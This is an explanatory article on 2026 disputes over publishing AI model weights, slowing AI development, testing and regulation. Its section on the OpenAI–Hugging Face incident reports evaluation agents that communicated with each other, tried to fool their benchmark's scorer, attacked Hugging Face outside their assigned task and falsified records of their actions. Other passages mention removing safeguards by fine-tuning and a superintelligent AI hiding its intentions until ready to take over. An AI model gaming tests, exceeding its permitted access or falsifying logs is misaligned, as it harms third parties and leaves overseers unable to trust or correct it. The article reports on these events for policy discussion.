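# Disagreements in AI policy over open models, slowing development, testing and regulation

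## What is being argued about, and by whom

AI policy covers the laws, voluntary agreements and company practices that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. In 2026 the most prominent debate is about the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The four main questions are whether developers should publish these models for anyone to download and alter, whether development should slow down or stop, how developers or outsiders should test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and what the law should require of the companies.

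Advocates, meaning everyone who argues publicly for a position, include companies and their staff, campaign groups, researchers, commentators and politicians. Many have money or political office at stake, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Nvidia sells the chips that many AI models run on, Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models whose inner workings they keep private, and Hugging Face runs a site where developers publish open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a political committee backing Donald Trump, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

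The four questions depend on different facts, so answering one does not settle the other three. Whether to publish a model depends largely on whether attackers or defenders gain more from having it. The case for slowing down depends on how near the danger is and whether a company or country that slows down will be overtaken by one that does not. The usefulness of a testing rule is limited by how much tests can reveal. Someone can therefore consistently hold that published models improve security and that the race to build stronger ones is going too fast.

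### The basic terms

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a closed model. Users send it text and receive answers, but OpenAI keeps the weights. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is an open-weight model because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can study how the developer made it. The ATOM Project (2025), a campaign for American open models, classifies Olmo, a family of mostly small models from the research institute Ai2, as fully open.

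A company that runs a closed model can refuse a request, watch for abuse or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by companies in favour of publishing weights, concedes this.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own records so that it drafts discharge letters in the hospital's usual style. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusal to help with a cyberattack, which is why it comes up so often in arguments about safety. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. For example, a developer might put a million questions to Claude and train a cheaper model to reproduce the answers. Developers routinely use distillation on their own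 models, and the dispute is over companies that use it on a competitor's models.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones are released. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra was one when OpenAI released it in September 2026.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Three months later OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". People may still choose what to build and check the result, so the share of code AI writes doesn't measure the speed of development. But both companies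 treat the trend as a safety problem, and much of the case for slowing down is based on it.

### From the 2023 pause letter to the summer of 2026

The modern dispute can conveniently be dated to March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than that model. Elon Musk, whose foundation was one of the institute's major donors, co-signed the letter, but the six months passed without a pause. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the letter had more than 1,800 signatures by the end of March and that four researchers whose work it cited had objected to it. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, complained that it overlooked harms already taking place.

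In October 2025 the same institute organised a shorter statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). The prohibition would last until the public wants the technology and scientists broadly agree that it is safe, whereas the institute's earlier demand was for a fixed period.

Events in the spring of 2026 brought the developers into the argument. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4, Axios reported, the company became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. An accident followed that nearly everyone in the debate has since cited.

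### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each AI agent (a model that acts over many steps with software tools) had to attack a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that it did not plan to release. It had made the models less likely to refuse, so that it could find the upper limit of their ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without direct internet access.

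The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent evaluation organisation, and two of its staff wrote the report with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve because of a fault in the benchmark. They began working out how to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Their recorded reasoning shows agents joining the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

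Accounts of the motive differ slightly. OpenAI (2026) first described models so focused on the test that they broke in to get its solutions. A month later, METR judged that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, more than to get the answers. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified passage, always on a small scale.

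The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The investigation's scope did not include a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

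Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew who was responsible. The disclosure described access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its site, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. OpenAI later added that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services. The damage was modest compared with large data thefts, but people were alarmed that no human had directed the attack.

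Each side can draw support from the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. When his staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder, so the staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Those who want limits on open weights can point out that OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model and locked it away, which nobody could have done with a model whose weights had been published.

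The harm occurred during a safety evaluation, before any release, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted OpenAI to share far more detail. METR has since called for independent researchers to trace such behaviour to its causes, down to particular training runs if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this could take weeks or months.

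Advocates of slowing down used the episode to support their case. In a September 4 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called the behaviour of such agents a "warning shot" and argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Opponents of new laws can also use the episode to support theirs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, and no statute required it to do so.

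### From July to December 2026

Two open letters appeared within days of OpenAI's admission. The first, dated July 24, responded to talk in Washington of banning Chinese open models rather than to the admission. In it, Microsoft and eventually 235 companies, by Willison's count in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), urged the government not to restrict open weights. In the second, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build the means of slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the large developers agreed with the White House in early August on a voluntary framework for frontier models, and that the government annoyed smaller firms by keeping its contents private.

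The tone sharpened in September, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making a model's aims match human intentions) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios reported both remarks in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, along with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reply that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay with a detailed plan for slowing down. On September 29, Trump and the heads of the main companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have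 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The midterm elections of November 3 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the Congress that convenes in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Any bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, presents that constraint as an opening for a light law.

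Members of Congress had drafted three serious proposals for regulating AI by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

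### The groups, and where they overlap

The advocates fall into seven loose groups. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes where the leading executives stood in mid-September, and *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) does the same for politicians.

| Group | Examples | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that back open weights | Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face | No early restrictions on publishing weights |
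| Closed-model developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Common standards for testing frontier models; from Anthropic, also action against large-scale distillation |
| Groups seeking a ban | Future of Life Institute; Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A prohibition on superintelligence |
| Those seeking pacing | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*; the state lawmakers of the September 4 letter | A slower, coordinated growth in capabilities |
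| China hawks | Scott Bessent; Representative Brian Mast | An American lead over China, by refusing to pause or by tightening controls on chip exports |
| Opponents of new rules | Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks, the Cato Institute | Reliance on market pressure, existing liability and companies' own judgement |
| Those who want law aimed at present harms | Margaret Mitchell; local opponents of data centres | Rules on matters such as bias, surveillance and the local costs of data centres |

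Few prominent participants fit in a single row. OpenAI signed the letter on open weights, and Altman says it also helped word the petition on pacing. OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety requirements, but Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accuses it of working to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states. Microsoft organised the open-weights letter, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomes "deliberate pacing" and outside evaluators embedded in the companies, as long as a handful of firms do not run the whole effort. Zuckerberg shares Microsoft's view of open weights but rejects a coordinated slowdown. Musk backs the slowdown but doubts that officials can judge whether a model is fit for release, and wants competitors to review each other's models instead.

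Party doesn't reliably predict people's positions either. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him of the need to slow down. Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, tells the worried companies to slow themselves down and leave their competitors alone. People who fear China also favor different policies. Bessent cites that fear as a reason to oppose any pause, while Amodei, who shares it, wants both a crackdown on distillation and an attempt to coordinate with Beijing.

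The large American developers disagree least about open weights, at least in public. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX all signed the July 24 letter. Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later. It warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

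## The case for publishing model weights

The letter of July 24 was a response to Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced the model on July 16 and promised to publish its 2.8 trillion weights on July 27. Independent testers ranked it between first and third in the world, depending on the test, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed the best closed models. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reported that British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at hacking.

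Some American officials had wanted to curb Chinese models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese models. Security agencies considered a public warning, and the White House considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for any breach. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all four plans, but some of them had since left, and K3 revived the idea.

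A White House official dismissed talk of a ban as "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. But Scott Bessent said publicly that Chinese companies that covertly distilled American models could face sanctions and Entity List designations. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that no such designation had followed by mid-October.

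### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

Microsoft and Nvidia led a first group of 25 signatories that included Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the open-source organisations Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, by Microsoft's count.

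Most of them can expect to make money from open models. Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD profit from a model no matter who trained it. According to Fortune, Nvidia also needs other customers because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips, partly by building their own. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers, and they can sell access to a published model without having paid to develop it. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day its weights came out.

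Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, wants cheaper suppliers. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, but Fortune suggests the company may fear that officials will decide which models companies can offer. In June, the government effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns.

### Cost, competition and control

On economic grounds, the signatories argue that a startup or university that can't afford to train an advanced model can adapt a published one. A larger company can keep an expensive frontier model for hard problems and use a smaller one for routine work, such as sorting a million customer emails a day.

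Decent evidence suggests that open models are cheaper on average. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites a study in which closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. The study estimated that moving demand to open models could have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025. That figure holds only if open models would have done the same work well enough. Some large buyers are acting on that assumption. AT&T runs about a quarter of its AI use on open models and expects the share to reach 80%.

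K3 is a poor example of the saving. Moonshot charged $3 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 for a million of output. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares K3 with an earlier Chinese model, concludes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Most of the other providers charged the same as Moonshot. Anyone could download the weights for free, but they had to pay for the computers needed to run a model of that size.

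The signatories argue that published weights create competition among cloud, chip and application companies as well as among model developers. If ten companies can offer the same model, they have to compete on price or service. Nearly 200 startups, organised as the Little Tech Association, asked the administration for targeted safeguards instead of a ban. Suhail Doshi, a member of the group, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and push their business to Anthropic.

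However, publishing weights doesn't always open the market fully. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Moonshot therefore calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

The third economic argument is that open weights give companies more control over the models they use. A company that builds its products on a closed model depends on the provider's prices, terms and continued existence, and has to send its data to someone else's computers. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that access can end suddenly for reasons unrelated to the customer. A company with its own copy of a model can keep running it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone,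 which can't wait for a distant data centre to respond or stop working when the connection fails.

### Security and the Hugging Face investigation

The signatories also argue that open weights make everyone safer, which is the most disputed part of their case. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, rehearse and respond to attacks.

Advocates' favourite example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events, far too many for staff to read quickly. Hugging Face first tried closed models, but the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked it. In a later report, which Brookings quotes, the company named the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and complained that their guardrails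 "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

The team used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Nvidia made the case central to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies it launched on July 27 to build shared security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face's own disclosure is narrower and describes using the model for forensic analysis. Hugging Face also drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

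The example is good evidence that a defender can need a model it controls, but weaker evidence for publishing the most powerful models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, even though Uren judged that open-weight models were not yet capable of the kind of hacking under investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI also already give selected security firms and researchers access to their strongest cybersecurity models. Such access could prevent the refusals, but the defender would still have to send sensitive data to an outside company, and a small firm might not realise it needed access until an attack had begun.

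A second security argument is that outsiders who have the weights can test a model as often as they like, look for weaknesses and try out new safeguards without the developer's permission. The signatories compare this with open-source software, which can be more secure than secret code because many programmers examine it.

The comparison with open-source software only partly works. A programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way, and publishing the weights reveals nothing directly about the training data. Outside researchers can still learn far more from a copy of the weights than from a chat window, because they can alter the model and measure what happens inside it. But when a closed developer fixes a model, every customer gets the fix, whereas people who have downloaded an open model have to replace it themselves.

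Lastly on security, the signatories argue that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". If most hospitals and banks used the same provider, one breach or outage could affect them all at once. Open weights would remove the dependence on one company's servers, but not necessarily the dependence on one model. The American Action Forum reports that developers have built more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, and a hidden flaw in a Qwen model could pass to many of the models built from it.

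### What the letter concedes and requests

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Nobody can recall published weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They say prohibition is the wrong response, mainly because defenders would lose access too.

Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, answers the problem of recall more directly in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He points out that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers. A criminal who uses a downloaded model was never a customer, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. Much of the strongest open-weight work also comes from developers outside US jurisdiction. This is a strong argument against expecting American rules to eliminate dangerous models worldwide, but it is less persuasive about the next release. A developer can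 keep control of a model more capable than any yet published by keeping its weights secure, so the decision to publish still matters.

The signatories ask the government for three kinds of help:

- affordable computing power for startups and researchers;
- public investment in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation;
- no "premature restrictions" on open models.

They also want officials to treat distillation as a normal technique and to pursue unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. The letter does not define "premature" or set a level of ability above which a developer should withhold weights. It favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which, read literally, would rule out acting on a danger predicted by tests until it had hurt someone. NVIDIA's statement for the alliance goes slightly further by calling for rigorous evaluation and clear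 rules against malicious use, though it too opposes blanket restrictions on frontier open models.

### Three reasons for openness

People who favour open models want different things from them, and the differences matter once the discussion turns to particular policies.

Many companies and politicians see open weights as industrial policy. They expect the country whose models others build on to gain customers and influence over technical standards. Brookings argues that policies impeding American open-weight developers would be the greatest single threat to American leadership in AI. It compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices in the United States while Chinese manufacturers took over markets abroad.

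The same reasoning can support restrictions on foreign models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by two committee chairmen, who found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want, and recommended building one. They also compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. Someone who supports openness for this reason may care a great deal about who publishes the weights. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that China's president, Xi Jinping, had made his own appeal for openness a week before the July 24 letter, which made it awkward to present open weights as a distinctively American cause.

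Others value openness because it keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that if a handful of firms control the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price, and whose values the models reflect. He adds that the longer someone uses one service, the more of their history it holds and the harder it is to leave. Governments also gain leverage, because an order to one company can cut off everyone who depends on it. David Sacks accuses the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

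This argument doesn't depend on open models being cheaper or more secure. Its weak point is that weights are only one source of power. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory, so most people who use it will still rent access from a company with large data centres. Krikorian, who shares the concern, thinks power is already moving to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can remember, open and do. Someone whose emails, calendar and past conversations are locked inside one company's harness may find it hard to leave, even if the model is open. He therefore advises developers to use open harnesses and store their data in portable formats.

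Landay goes further and argues that published weights alone don't make a model open. They let people run it, but "you still can't see how the thing was built", so he calls this "open distribution". He wants models to be fully open, though a thorough account of the training data that others can audit may replace the data itself. Without either, researchers can only guess from the finished system which texts its cultural assumptions came from and how fairly those texts represent different groups. Landay also notes that the main technical advances behind today's models came from published research that other scientists could question and build on. He wants universities to build leading models, since they can work on longer timelines than companies and on questions that may never earn money.

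A university has since shown that something close to this is possible. In November the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released six fully open models. Its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists the published material:

- 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at successive stages of training;
- 21.6 terabytes of training data;
- logs from 58 training runs;
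- the code for training and testing.

The university published software that regenerates some of the later training data, instead of the data itself. The release includes two pairs of models, with both models in each pair trained on identical batches of data. If the models in a pair differ, researchers can rule out the data as the cause, which is rarely possible when developers publish only the final weights.

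In the team's comparison with four open-weight rivals, including GLM-5.2, the largest model ranked first or second on most tests of programming and multi-step tasks but did less well on expert-level science. The comparison did not include K3, which is more than seven times as large. The result makes it hard to argue that a fully open model must be second-rate, though few universities could afford such a project. A company also gives up more with full openness than by publishing only the weights, because competitors can see how the model was made.

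### Is openness only a business strategy?

Emily Forlini of Fortune wrote that she did not believe the companies' talk of democracy and American leadership, because everyone opposing a ban had a business reason to do so. The other side has business interests too. Dario Amodei, who disputes that openness necessarily favours defenders, has acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield Anthropic from competition, though he denies that this was ever his aim. Dismissing arguments because of financial interest would exclude almost everyone in the dispute.

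The accusation also doesn't fit some supporters well. Accepting Landay's argument would require companies on both sides to reveal more than they want to. Hugging Face benefits commercially from open models, but it declined to use its investigation to argue against safeguards on closed models.

In a piece published by Mozilla, Krikorian reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue, and he calls the difference "the prize" in the current fight. Low prices probably explain much of the difference. If closed models cost six times as much for the same work, open models would bring in only about 8% of the revenue for doing a third of the work. Developers of open models are giving up a good deal of income, at least for now, while companies that sell chips, computing and applications benefit from cheap models.

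Business interest helps explain what the letter leaves out. The signatories ask the government for computing power and datasets but promise nothing themselves, and the closed developers among them do not commit to publishing their best models. Business interest also affects how long companies will keep publishing weights. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, said in late 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" so that people would use the company's models. Uren reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, users would keep the versions they had already downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for newer ones.

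## The case for limits on powerful open-weight models

People who want limits on open-weight models make two arguments, which they often conflate. The safety argument is that nobody can recall published weights, anyone can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't see what people do with it. These problems are the same wherever the model was made. The argument about China is that American companies may come to depend on Chinese models, that those models may behave in ways their users don't notice, and that Chinese developers may have built them with abilities copied from American ones. Most of these worries would remain if the Chinese models were closed.

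The two arguments support different policies. Banning American companies from using Kimi K3 would make them less dependent on Moonshot, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the model. Testing every powerful model for its ability to help with biological weapons would address misuse but wouldn't reduce that dependence.

### Why published weights are harder to control

Once a developer publishes the weights, the model's trained refusals are its only remaining safeguard. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from a European think tank, explains that anyone can cheaply remove these refusals by fine-tuning the model. Users can also weaken them by accident. CFG cites research in which fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose weakened its safeguards, and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital that trains a model to write discharge letters could therefore damage the model's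 refusals without knowing.

The danger grows with the model's abilities. In late September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai (Zhipu), rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Two months earlier, government testers had found K3 well behind the frontier at hacking. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen of two House committees estimate that someone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

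The chairmen conclude that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example, a gap of about five months between Mythos and GLM-5.3, is weak evidence that the lag has shrunk much. But it means that an ability Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release was available to everyone within half a year.

Supporters of limits also point to South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open-weight models, but it doesn't show whether the attack would have failed without one.

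In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts much of the safety argument but doubts that keeping weights private would do much against attackers who can pay to train their own model or steal someone else's. This doubt does not apply to less capable attackers, who are probably far more numerous.

### Anthropic's position

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position on July 27. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also argued that banning Chinese models from American businesses wouldn't address either of his main fears.

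His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may make this second danger worse, whichever country they come from, but the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses.

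Amodei supports three measures instead:

- stopping sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and cracking down on smuggling;
- deterring industrial-scale distillation;
- compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

The chip and distillation measures mainly address the concern about China, and testing addresses the concern about safety. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work. He thinks Beijing might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too.

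He disagrees with the industry's open letter on a fairly narrow point. He accepts that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but not that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on things outside the model, such as how fast a country can make vaccines.

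Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules only large companies can afford. Mishcon de Reya considers the exemption for less capable models a real answer to this charge, as long as AI companies don't set the thresholds alone. The firm is less convinced by the China argument. Anthropic sells its models to the American government and military, so it is objecting to the wrong state having powerful AI. The firm writes that this may be good American policy, "but it is not a safety argument".

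### Scott Alexander's objection

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worries about existential risk from AI, found Anthropic's position ambiguous. In his August Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he pointed out that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" could then exclude all the best ones. According to Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3, open models reached that point in September.

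Amodei doesn't say that a model with dangerous abilities must stay closed, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer. But when a closed model does badly in a test, its developer can add monitoring or restrict access to trusted customers, while a developer that wants to publish weights can do neither. Unless someone finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning, the same test will block more open models than closed ones. That may be justified, but it hinders open development, and Alexander asks supporters of such policies to admit this.

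Alexander is neutral on open weights. He doubts that publishing ever more powerful models can continue for long, but he doesn't want safety advocates to spend their influence on stopping it now. He argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once one begins, so advocates should demand early action only where the first warning would come too late.

He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think criminal hacking is, because although hackers with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet became unusable. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and an AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people would be enough to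 provoke a ban.

Alexander concedes that AI may improve so fast, and bioterrorism is so rare, that nobody attempts an attack between those two points. But he argues that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

A ban after the first attack also could not recall the model the attacker used, or any other model already published. Waiting until then is safe only if the first models to cause visible harm are much weaker than those that could cause a catastrophe. That seems likely for hacking, where attacks are common and vary in scale, but is less certain for biology.

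Alexander's prediction had a small test in the autumn, when Washington took only mild measures against Chinese models after the Korean breaches. The Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), but the administration did not restrict private use. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, since the victims were abroad and Alexander was imagining a much larger shock.

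### Dependence and hidden behaviour

The House report of November 20 is the fullest official statement of the China argument. The Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar wrote it after spending seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, use Chinese models. They also received classified briefings. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

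The chairmen regard open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy. They quote researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means offering the models cheaply and profiting once customers find it hard to leave. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) makes a similar argument about companies that give away weights and sell the services around them. The chairmen say Chinese developers have already begun charging large users through new licence terms, such as those Moonshot set for K3.

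They warn that Chinese models could be harder to remove than Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Developers can adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. However, a company that already has the weights depends on China mainly for newer versions.

The evidence of hidden behaviour is stronger for bias and poor security than for sabotage. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, collects much of it. American government testers found that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when they run on American computers. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the party considers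 sensitive. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

These are good reasons to test a model before using it in a bank or a power station. None of them shows that a developer planted a flaw on purpose, and careless training could produce similar results.

The chairmen do not recommend a general ban. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, their 12 recommendations include:

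- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product;
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure;
- systematic government testing of Chinese models;
- an American open-weight initiative.

A ban limited to sensitive work may be hard to enforce fully. The former State Department official notes that code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor, and Cursor already offers Z.ai's models to programmers. A bill of materials would reveal such cases only if it also listed the models used to write the code.

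Administration officials had discussed a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Treasury and the White House science office had taken part in the discussions, but it was unclear in mid-November whether the idea was gaining support. A disclosure rule would discourage the use of Chinese models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing.

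Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, replied that it mostly uses American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Customers could not tell from a notice on its website whether that arrangement was safe. The former State Department official thinks labels are meaningless unless the government also publishes thorough evaluations.

### The distillation dispute

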